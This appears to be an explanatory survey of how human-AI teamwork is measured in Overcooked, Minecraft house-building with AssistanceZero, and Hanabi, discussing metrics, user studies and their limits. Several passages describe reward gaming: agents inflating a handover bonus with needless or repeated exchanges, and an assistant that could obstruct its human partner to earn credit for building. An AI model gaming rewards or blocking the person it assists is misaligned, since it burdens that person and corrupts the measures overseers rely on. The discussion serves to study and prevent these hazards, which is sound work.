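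Using a measure as a target also gives an agent a reason to inflate it. The rules already exclude the simplest trick, passing one onion back and forth, but not a needless handover in one direction. An agent standing next to the pot with an onion could put it on the counter and leave the person to drop it in. This handover counts as constructive because the onion ends up in a soup and never comes back, even though the agent has given the person an extra job.

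The size of the bonus determines how many soups the team can lose before passing everything lowers the agent's reward. Suppose each constructive handover earns 0.3 points on top of the 20 for a soup. A soup with four handovers then earns 21.2 points, so the agent gains from passing everything as long as the team loses less than about 6% of its soups. With a bonus of 5 points, the same soup earns 40, and the agent gains even if the team loses almost half its soups.

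This kind of problem has come up in practice. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, found that directly rewarding handovers in Overcooked could lead agents to repeat local exchanges that earned the bonus without getting any more cooking done. They instead reward an action for making it more likely that a teammate will soon do something significant:

bonus = predicted chance of a follow-up, given the action − predicted chance without that information

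If the difference is negative, the bonus is zero. The subtraction removes credit for what the teammate would probably have done anyway. Since influence on a partner can be useless, a later stage of training rewards agents for moving towards the patterns of high-scoring teams. Sheng and Paleja tested the resulting agents with 30 participants, in teams of two people and one agent, and report better team performance than with rival methods.

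Some safeguards are simpler. *NestRL* (2026) describes a version of Overcooked in which agents earn half a point for interacting with an object, but only the first time. Progress on a recipe earns 1 point and a finished dish earns 10. The reward used by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues is closer to the reason for passing an onion. It depends on how many steps an agent saves by using a counter instead of walking, so an agent next to the pot would gain nothing from putting its onion down.

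### Shares, idle time and collisions

Other process measures need less machinery. The most obvious is each partner's share of the work. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports a study in which people made burgers with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model of the time. The researchers divided each burger into events that happen only once, such as cooking the beef or serving, and calculated

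agent's share = events completed by the agent ÷ events completed by either partner

The researchers counted only events that contributed to correctly delivered burgers. One version of the agent had an extra module that inferred the person's habits and plans. In simulation with a fixed scripted partner, the module raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. With 68 people, it made no significant difference to teams' best scores. The agent's share of the work rose by two percentage points, and people felt that the agent understood them better. The module seems to have helped people mostly by improving how the work felt.

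No share of the work is obviously the right one. An agent that does 80% of the work may be sparing the person effort or taking over a job they wanted to do. People may also want a particular part of the job, like the participants in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* who gradually took over serving. Speed also affects shares, because a fast agent can finish most of the tasks before a person gets to them. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) changed Overcooked so that both players move at the same time, to keep the AI's speed from dominating the score.

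Counting productive actions avoids giving credit for mere activity. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-Overcooked*, compare what a cook has done with a list of correct steps. In its simplest form, with progress and wasted actions weighted equally, the score is

2 × correct steps completed in order ÷ (steps on the list + actions taken)

For a list of eight steps, four correct actions give a score of 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. A fifth correct action raises it to 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77, while a useless one lowers it to 8 ÷ 13, or 0.62. The change in score shows whether an action moved the work forward. Sun and colleagues used these changes to judge requests and responses between pairs of language models, in kitchens where neither could finish alone. They had to write out the correct sequences by hand for all 30 tasks, which would be much harder in an open kitchen with several orders at once. An action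 can also be productive without helping the partner, as when both cooks fetch a dish for the same soup and only one needed to.

Idle time is easy to record but hard to interpret. *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (2022) distinguishes teams in which each player takes sole charge of certain jobs from teams in which both do whatever comes next. In the first kind, a cook who only serves will stand around while the soup cooks, and this may be part of a good plan. In the second, the same pause could mean that the cook is stuck. The measure is more useful when researchers record why a player stopped, for example because the partner was blocking the way. It also matters which player is idle, because an agent that waits so that a person can keep moving saves that person time.

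Counting collisions measures one kind of harm directly, but an agent can avoid collisions by standing in a corner. A brief bump and a long standoff also count the same unless researchers record how long each lasts. Some studies ask participants instead. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* had people rate whether the agent frequently blocked their progress, and Zhang and colleagues asked whether it frequently got in their way. These answers can reflect obstruction without a collision, such as when the agent takes the last free pot just before the person reaches it.

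## Building houses in Minecraft: work saved against working alone

Most of the Overcooked studies didn't record how people did without an agent, so they can't show how much work an agent saves. Laidlaw and colleagues made that comparison in Minecraft, a game in which players build with cubic blocks. Each participant built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, while the researchers counted how many blocks the participant placed or broke. Participants could see a transparent blueprint of the finished house, but the assistants couldn't, so they had to infer the design from the participant's actions.

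### A goal that only the person can see

This is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal, θ, known only to the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an early definition of such games. The joint return J is defined as before, except that it also averages over possible goals. The person's policy can depend on θ, but the assistant's can depend only on what has happened so far in the round.

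In the Minecraft version, the goal θ is a whole house. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each holds one of ten block types, counting air. This allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Both players have unlimited blocks, so an assistant can't help by fetching materials. It can help with some jobs, such as digging a foundation, while knowing very little about the house, but it needs much more specific knowledge to add the final decorations.

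The reward depends on a distance d, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current structure into the target house:

reward for one step = d(before) − d(after)

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward moving away from the target, but its explanation makes clear that the reward is meant for moving closer. A correct block action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whichever player does it. Walking earns nothing.

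Because each reward is a difference in distance, the rewards over a round add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A finished 100-block house therefore earns 100 points whether the person built it alone, the assistant built half of it, or the two made a dozen mistakes and fixed them all. The plain team score measures only how much of the house got built. In training, a discount factor of 0.95 makes early blocks worth more than late ones, so the assistant is rewarded for speeding up the work, but not for saving the person effort in itself.

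### How AssistanceZero predicts and plans

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy towards actions that earn more reward. The resulting assistant built almost nothing. Its reward depended partly on the person's actions, which it could influence only indirectly, and its guesses about an unknown house were often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in its rewards was that touching blocks lost points.

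The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the system that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network with a memory of the round outputs the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, the person's likely next action, a set of promising actions for the assistant, and an estimate of future reward.

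A search then simulates possible futures. It picks an action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from the network's predictions, works out the resulting structure, and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses that still seem possible. It repeats this 100 times for each decision in training and 20 times in evaluation, about as many as it can do in real time. The network learns to favour the actions the search ranked highest and to predict the house and the person's actions better.

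Suppose the network predicts a 70% chance that a block of earth must be removed for the foundation. Breaking it has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance is only 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant does better by waiting for more evidence. In one round of the human study, after a participant dug the outline of a foundation, the assistant started breaking the blocks inside it.

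The assistant needed memory to help. In a test with a simulated builder, it built about 25% of the house with memory, but its net contribution was slightly negative without it. Turning off search during play made no difference, so the advantage over PPO came from better training rather than extra computation during play.

No theorem guarantees that such an assistant will be close to the best possible. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a general version of the game that the two players repeat many times. They give efficient algorithms that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned, and prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Houses are regular enough that an assistant may do much better than this worst-case limit, but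 only a test can show whether it does.

### Three measures and a 100-block house

In simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much of the house the pair completed, how many blocks the person placed or broke, and what share of the house the assistant built. That share can be negative (one version of the PPO assistant scored −14.4%), so the assistant's mistakes evidently reduce it.

Suppose a person working alone would build a 100-block house with 100 placements. With an assistant that places 30 blocks correctly and 10 wrongly, the person places the other 70 and removes the 10 mistakes, so 80 actions replace 100. The pair completes the whole house either way, so the first measure shows no difference. After subtracting mistakes, the assistant's share is 20%, which here is also the share of the person's work that it saved. If the person makes no mistakes and has to undo all of the assistant's,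 then

actions saved = assistant's correct blocks − assistant's wrong blocks

An assistant that places 30 blocks correctly and 30 wrongly saves nothing, even though almost a third of the finished house is its work.

The person may not have to undo every mistake. In another round of the study, the assistant built the stone walls one block too high. The participant broke one extra block, and the assistant took this as a correction and broke the rest. If the 10 wrong blocks in the example were the top row of a wall, the person might need only 71 actions instead of 80.

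But the person also has to find the assistant's mistakes. If they have to check all 40 of its blocks, the saving of 20 actions disappears when checking a block takes at least half as long as placing one. The count of block actions would still be 80, because it doesn't include checking.

A low action count is a good sign only if the house gets finished, because someone who gives up halfway also places few blocks. In the study with people, participants had to complete the house in every condition, so their action counts could be compared fairly. The simulated builders often ran out of time, so their first two measures must be read together.

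### Which simulated builder is most like a person?

An assistant needs far more practice than volunteers could provide, so the researchers compared eight models of human players to find a suitable training partner. Two, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, learned to build houses as efficiently as they could. Three were behaviour clones like the ones in Overcooked. They learned from 18 recordings of five people, who built alone in half the recordings and with an experienced Minecraft player in the other half. The last three used piKL, which searches for actions that earn reward but starts from a clone's predictions so it stays close to what a person would do.

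One test measured how well each model predicted people's actions. Its score, the cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. A lower score is better. The other test had each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its progress with people's.

| Builder | Cross-entropy | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
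|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The clone was the best predictor in the table but built much too slowly. In the prediction test, a model is given a real person's situation, predicts one action, and is then given the person's next situation regardless of its prediction, so its errors can't accumulate. They do accumulate when the model builds a house by itself, as with the Overcooked clones.

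PPO and AlphaZero had the opposite problem. A house can be built in many equally good orders, and a model can be excellent at building without predicting which order a person will choose. Suppose people are equally likely to start at any of four corners. A model that assigns each corner a 25% chance has a cross-entropy of ln 4, or about 1.4. A model that assigns one corner 97% and each of the others 1% scores about 3.5, although it may build just as well. PPO and AlphaZero were also far faster than people, who had finished only 42% of the house when the models were almost done.

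piKL did well on both tests, but the match in speed is partly by design. A setting controls how closely it follows the clone, and at the three values in the paper it had completed 60%, 44% or 36% of the house after five minutes. The researchers chose the middle one because it built at about the same speed as people while still predicting their actions well. Five people are also a small sample of how people build. And piKL plans as if its partner will do nothing, so it never leaves the roof for the assistant to finish, which a real person might do after seeing that the assistant is good at roofs.

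The human model also affects what an assistant concludes from a person's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to add blocks to one of two possible shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two equally good moves for the other shape. The robot assumes that the person plays as if alone. If it starts with 30% confidence in the right shape, a block at the side raises this only to

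0.3 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The robot still assigns the other shape a higher probability, and completes it. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and the result is the same wrong shape. The person cannot prevent this if the robot initially gives the right shape a probability below one-third. A robot that models people as choosing moves partly as signals avoids the problem. In Minecraft, the person can also break a misplaced block.

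Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL model from the table needed 250 actions alone, 230 with an assistant trained with the PPO builder, 204 with one trained with the clone, and 183 with one trained with the same piKL model. In some combinations, the partner needed more actions than it did alone. The PPO builder, for example, went from 389 actions to 529 with the assistant trained with the clone, so an assistant can create a lot of work for a partner who builds in an unfamiliar way.

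These tests suggest that a more realistic human model produces a better assistant, but they always scored the assistant with another human model. Only one of the eight assistants was later tested with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, provide better evidence, though for chat rather than building. They trained chat assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practised with, then had 283 people compare them. The assistant that practised with a language model playing a user was not detectably better than the original assistant, but the one that practised with a model fitted to real users' messages beat the original in 58% of comparisons.

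### The simulated result

The main comparison was between the assistant that had trained with the piKL model from the table and two assistants that learned by prediction and imitation. The first of these two, which resembled code autocompletion, learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated rounds with the blueprint removed, and acted when it was confident. The second started from the same network and then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in half of the recordings, much as chatbots learn from example answers.

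| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation-trained | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The simulated person needed 27% fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone, and less than 2% fewer with the imitation-trained assistant. The share of the house completed, which is the equivalent of a team score, was almost the same in every row, so the difference would not have been visible from that measure alone.

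AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because its partner was the same model it had trained with. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which applies assistance games to conversation, avoids this by using a simulated user that differs from the assistant's internal user model. The advantage probably did not decide the Minecraft result, because the same assistant also cut the plain clone's actions from 200 to 159. However, that clone came from the same 18 recordings as the training partner, so the two were not very different.

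The imitation-trained assistant was also at a disadvantage because it had only nine recordings of a good assistant to learn from. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its failure, but more recordings might have helped. The result is good evidence that AssistanceZero made better use of a small amount of human data, and weaker evidence against imitation in general.

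### Sixteen people, four ways to build

Each of the 16 participants in the human study received a different house, which none of the assistants had seen before, and built it alone once for practice. They then built it four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player who, like the AI assistants, couldn't see the blueprint.

People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so the assistants would have looked better than they were if everyone had built alone first. The researchers therefore used 16 orders of the conditions, one for each participant, balanced so that every condition came first, second, third and fourth equally often. They didn't tell participants anything about the assistants, including whether the three differed.

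After each round with an assistant, participants rated its overall helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

Participants praised how AssistanceZero learned from corrections and said the imitation-trained assistant didn't help at all. The simulation had therefore ranked the two assistants correctly. As in Overcooked, though, one of the two was nearly useless, so this was an easy test.

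The human expert's results show how much an assistant could help without seeing the blueprint. AssistanceZero's rating was close to the middle of the scale, about 60% of the way from the imitation-trained assistant's rating to the expert's. The paper's main text describes a sizeable gap between AssistanceZero and the expert, which is fairer than one caption's description of AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful.

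Laidlaw and colleagues measured work saved by dividing the number of blocks each participant placed or broke with an assistant by the number they needed alone. This keeps large houses and clumsy builders from dominating the average. With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer actions than alone (one-sided t-test, p < .05). The paper shows the size of this reduction only in a chart, and the 27% figure from the simulation is not a substitute for it.

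A one-sided test checks for a difference in only one direction, here a reduction, which makes significance easier to reach. With 16 pairs of results, the average reduction has to be about 1.75 times its standard error, compared with 2.13 for a two-sided test. The researchers had good reason to expect a reduction because the simulation had predicted one. But assistants can also add work, as the PPO builder's 529 actions show, and a one-sided test does not distinguish an increase from no effect. The evidence that AssistanceZero saved people work is reasonable but not strong, and the ratings are more convincing than the p-value.

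### What a count of actions misses

The count covers only placing and breaking blocks, so it leaves out walking around the house to check the assistant's work or waiting for it to move out of a doorway. The blueprint also meant that people didn't have to decide what to build, which is a large part of ordinary building. An assistant that saved someone many placements might still interrupt their planning, and this study could not have detected that.

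Measuring time would capture the checking and waiting. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to infer a person's goal in simulated household tasks, such as setting a table, and measured how much faster the person finished with its help than alone. The speedup was 19.1% with a simulated person and 19.7% with 12 real participants. Without this training, the same model gave speedups of 2.3% and 2.6%. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model from Google, gave 17.7% in simulation and 23.4% with people. It therefore ranked below the trained model in simulation but above it with people, though with so few participants the latter difference was not significant (p = .24).

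The same researchers tested helpers in a simpler grid world, where Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup. Its guesses about the goal kept changing, so it kept changing direction and never picked anything up in time. The person would have done as much work as without it, so counting only the person's actions would not distinguish this helper from one that stood still.

A low count can also result from obstruction. When PPO failed, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, to give it a clearer signal. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting and do the work itself. Suppose each player would normally place half of a 100-block house. With the shared reward, the assistant earns 100 points for the finished house, and taking over the person's half gains it nothing unless the work goes faster.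 If it is rewarded only for its own blocks, it earns 50 points, but could earn up to 100 by stopping the person from building.

The researchers don't report any such blocking, and the assistants they trained this way built at most about 7% of the house. But if a more capable assistant did this, two of the three measures would improve, because the person would place fewer blocks and the assistant would build more of the house. The third, completion, would not reveal the problem as long as the assistant finished the job. Detecting it would require a record of what the person tried to do and couldn't, like the count of "steals" in the target-catching game.

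People may also prefer to do more of the work. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), participants steered a robot arm with help from two different systems. They grasped objects faster and with less input with one system, and noticed the difference in speed, but on average they leaned towards the other. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries either controlled a robot themselves or let it work autonomously. Autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

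Laidlaw and colleagues' questionnaire allowed for this by asking whether participants preferred building with the assistant to building alone.

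## Hanabi: team score against players' ratings

Nobody can play the card game Hanabi alone, so researchers compare one partner with another rather than comparing how a person does with and without an AI. They use the team's score and the players' opinions of the partner. People don't always want to play again with the partner they score well with.

### Hints and private codes

The two-player game uses 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one pile per colour in ascending order, and their score is the sum of the top cards, up to 25. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own.

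On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which the team can regain by discarding a card or completing a pile. The rules allow no other communication. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit on any pile, and the game ends early if all three are lost.

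Because hints are scarce, experienced players read more into them than their literal content. A hint about a newly drawn card, for example, often means "play this now". Self-play training also produces codes, but a person would be very unlikely to guess them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the first card from the left, which is the newest card if players add new cards on the left.

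Such codes work only between partners that learned them together. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which established the game as a test for AI, learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero with each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that agents trained with a stronger self-play method averaged 23.97 with a copy of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs (cross-play). In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

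### Other-play and off-belief learning

In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the colours. In each practice game, the program relabels them at random for each player, so one player's blue may be the other's red, and a code based on "blue" earns little reward. The agent learns to maximize

average of J(agent, relabelled copy of the agent) over all relabellings

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. When the agents also had to predict which of their own cards were playable, the cross-play score reached 22.07.

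Some codes still work after the colours are relabelled. One agent, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The method also requires researchers to know in advance which features of the game are interchangeable. Hanabi's colours obviously are, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding such symmetries is computationally hard in general.

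Off-belief learning starts from the literal meaning of hints. A level-one agent uses only the facts the game reveals and draws no conclusions from its partner's choice of action. A level-two agent assumes that its partner plays like a level-one agent, and each higher level likewise assumes a partner one level below. If the partner hints that a card is a 1, a level-one agent learns only that fact. A level-two agent can also infer why a level-one partner would have used a hint token on that card.

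Hu and colleagues tested other-play with 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. This self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play, where its partners were agents from training runs that differed only in their random starting values. Its cross-play score was therefore a very poor predictor of its score with people.

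### Similar scores, different ratings

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The researchers expected people to prefer the other-play agent because it had the higher published self-play score (24.1 compared with 23.0) and its training was designed for unfamiliar partners.

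After a practice game, 29 adults played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. About half played with each agent first. Team scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = .709). This gives no sign that either agent was much better, but with so few people and a different shuffle each game, it doesn't prove they were equally good.

The ratings did differ: when participants compared the agents on eight questions at the end, they favoured SmartBot on seven, including trust, reliability and which agent they preferred playing with. They were split on the eighth, mental workload. Some found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." A low workload rating could therefore mean that the partnership had failed, although it usually counts in a partner's favour.

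Some people strongly preferred the agent they had scored less with. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, and all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had earned 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Selecting people who did unusually well with one agent exaggerates that agent's advantage, and some of the difference may have come from the cards, but the example still shows that a person can reject a partner they have just done very well with.

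The 19 participants who considered themselves most experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the remaining ten did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner.

### Eight agents and 241 players

In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that can be taken without human players but predict how people will rate an agent. They had every agent in a large pool play 125 games with every other agent, then chose eight that covered a wide range of results to test with people.

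Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers analysed the last three games of each set. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score. After each set, they rated their agreement with eight statements about the games. The researchers added up the answers to six of these, such as "The bot and I have good teamwork" and "I trust the bot to do the right thing", to get a teamwork rating, reported on a scale of 0 to 35.

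The table lists the agents' scores in games without people alongside the paper's description of players' ratings of the agents. Any-Play is a learned agent trained with varied partners, as in fictitious co-play. HolmesBot follows hand-written rules, and RandomBot picks legal moves at random.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods | Teamwork rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
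| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 | Among the highest |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 | Among the highest |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 | Among the highest |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 | Low |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 | Low |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | – | 10.4 | Similar to other-play |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | – | 6.2 | Low |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | – | 1.6 | Lowest |

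The other-play and Any-Play agents did best with partners trained by other methods, yet people rated them low and scored fewer points with them than with the off-belief agents. Scores from this kind of cross-play depend heavily on which agents are in the pool. Several agents in this pool used the same underlying learning method as other-play, so a high score may partly reflect that similarity.

The similar ratings for SmartBot and other-play are surprising because participants in 2021 clearly preferred SmartBot, though the paper describes the ratings as largely supporting the earlier research. Experience may explain the difference. The novices in 2021 rated the two agents about equally, and about 60% of the 2025 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 3 or lower out of 7.

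### How well each measure predicted the ratings

Siu and colleagues calculated the correlation between each measure and the teamwork rating, with and without RandomBot, which was an outlier on many measures.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Team score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
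| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Variety of action-and-response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| How far one move predicts the partner's next | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Same action for the same situation, whatever else is going on | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
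| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Without RandomBot, differences in the team's score account for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20²). One reason is that the score depends on things other than the partner, such as the shuffle and the person's own skill. A team can score poorly with a sensible partner, or score well even if one player finds the other's hints baffling.

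The paper stresses that an agent's average score with other AIs predicted participants' ratings better than its score with the participants themselves. This comparison is unfair because each AI-only measure is averaged over many games and has one value per agent, while a person's score comes from three games and includes a lot of luck. The difference is also tiny (0.23 compared with 0.20), and the 0.23 comes from only five agents, because the rule-based ones have no separate training runs to compare. Averaging the human scores for each agent first would be fairer. The team score might then predict ratings well, since the off-belief agents did better than other-play and Any-Play in both human scores and ratings.

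The small number of agents is also a problem for action variety, which Siu and colleagues measure with entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₀ ln p₂₀)

Each p is the share of an agent's turns spent on one of the 20 possible moves, so the maximum entropy is ln 20, or about 3. RandomBot had the most varied actions, and people liked it least. The other seven agents' entropies ranged from 2.56 to 2.82, with the three off-belief agents at the top. Any other property that those three share would also correlate with high ratings. Recruiting 241 people made each agent's average rating more precise but didn't add agents, so the correlation is weak evidence that people would like an agent better if its actions were more varied.

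The best predictor of players' ratings was how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. Ratings were highest at middling values. Very low values mean the players hardly respond to each other, and very high ones could mean each move triggers a fixed response, as in a private code. The researchers fitted a curve to this measure but straight lines to the others, which gave this measure an advantage.

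### Moves that look irrational

The evidence on irrational moves is stronger because some of it concerns individual moves. Siu and colleagues counted the times the agent discarded a card that its information showed was playable, or played one that its information showed was not. Both moves are worse than an available alternative, at least in the short term. The researchers also gave participants a button to press whenever the agent's last move seemed "questionable", without defining the word.

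When people pressed the button after the agent played a card, 43% of the time the card was known not to fit. When they pressed it after a discard, 13% of the time the card was known to be playable, so most of the discards that bothered people were of some other kind. In games between AIs, each of these mistakes made up about 1% of turns or less for every agent except RandomBot, so people seem to have noticed them readily.

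The paper also estimates that each extra percentage point of playable cards discarded is associated with a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating. But apart from RandomBot, the agents' rates ranged only from about 0% to 0.5%. Across that range, the estimate implies a difference of about 4.5 points, and applying it outside the range is extrapolation.

A move can also look irrational and still help. Suppose an agent knows it has a playable red 2 and sees that the person holds the other one. It can discard its own card to recover a hint token and leave the person to play theirs. But the person can't see their own hand, so they only see their partner throw away a useful card. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that people may see as irrational, or explaining these moves beforehand. Avoiding such moves might make the agent more popular but lower the team's score.

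### What the ratings measure

Ratings can reveal problems that the score misses, such as frustration or confusing hints from the partner. They can also distinguish partners with similar scores. In Overcooked, for example, people preferred one of two agents even though they had delivered about the same amount of soup with each. A high score is of little value if people dislike the agent enough to stop using it. But a pleasant partner may contribute little, and Hanabi players disliked the other-play agent even though they did best with it.

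How closely players' ratings follow the team score also depends on what they are asked. In the 2021 study, people's agreement that "the team is playing well" rose slightly with the score (r = 0.28), but their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with it. The questions about trust and teamwork also differ from the Minecraft study's question about overall helpfulness, and none of these questions covers whether the person would have done better with a different partner.

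*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires to make such ratings more consistent. One measures how cooperative the partner seemed, for example whether it "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The other measures the sense of being a team, with separate questions about the team, the person's own contribution and the partner's. The researchers tested them with 409 people in three studies: 94 played Hanabi, 182 checked facts with chatbots, and 133 used a route planner for electric cars. The route planner study used only the first questionnaire, because a planner has too little agency to seem like a teammate.

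The Hanabi players played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The learned agent came from *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which found that most agents of this type played well only with partners they had trained with. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 6.

| Partner | Partner's cooperativeness | Sense of team | Own contribution | Partner's contribution |
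|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Learned agent | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Most of the ratings followed the expected order. The small gap between the person and the rule-based agent is hard to interpret, because participants learned whether their partner was human just before filling in the questionnaires. Knowing this can't explain the much larger gap between the two agents. However, the learned agent was a poor partner for strangers, so almost any sensible questionnaire should have detected the difference.

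People rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had. Their answers to those three questions also agreed poorly with one another in the Hanabi study, with a reliability of 0.37 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect consistency. Attig and colleagues suspect that people tend to see themselves as cooperative regardless, and that Hanabi gives them little chance to be uncooperative. Two questions about putting the shared goal before personal ones also worked badly, because the players had no competing goals. The researchers dropped another question, about whether the partner realized that the two had different approaches, because people were unsure how to answer it.

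The cooperativeness questionnaire is very reliable (0.93 on average across the studies), so its questions evidently measure something in common. That may partly be general approval, since scores correlated strongly with ratings of the partner's competence (0.74) and warmth (0.57), and people gave all these ratings in the same session. Attig and colleagues have yet to test whether the questionnaires predict task performance or error rates, so a high rating is good evidence that a partner seemed cooperative but much weaker evidence that it helped.

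### A proxy made from 100,000 games

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) instead built human proxies that any research group can use to test its agents. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. All the games follow the H-group conventions, which players learn and combine in different ways.

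The researchers first trained behaviour clones on these games. The clones were fragile: in self-play, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 66% and 76%. The researchers then improved them by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the clone:

training loss = (1 − λ) × loss from the game + λ × distance from the clone's choices

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, controls how closely the proxy follows the clone. Without the penalty, training produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both. All four proxies trained with the penalty (two for each number of players) scored zero in fewer than 1% of games.

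Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people. The proxies played well with the original clones in many games, so they had kept at least some of the clones' conventions. In human games held out of training, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones' did. The person's move was among the proxies' top four choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played.

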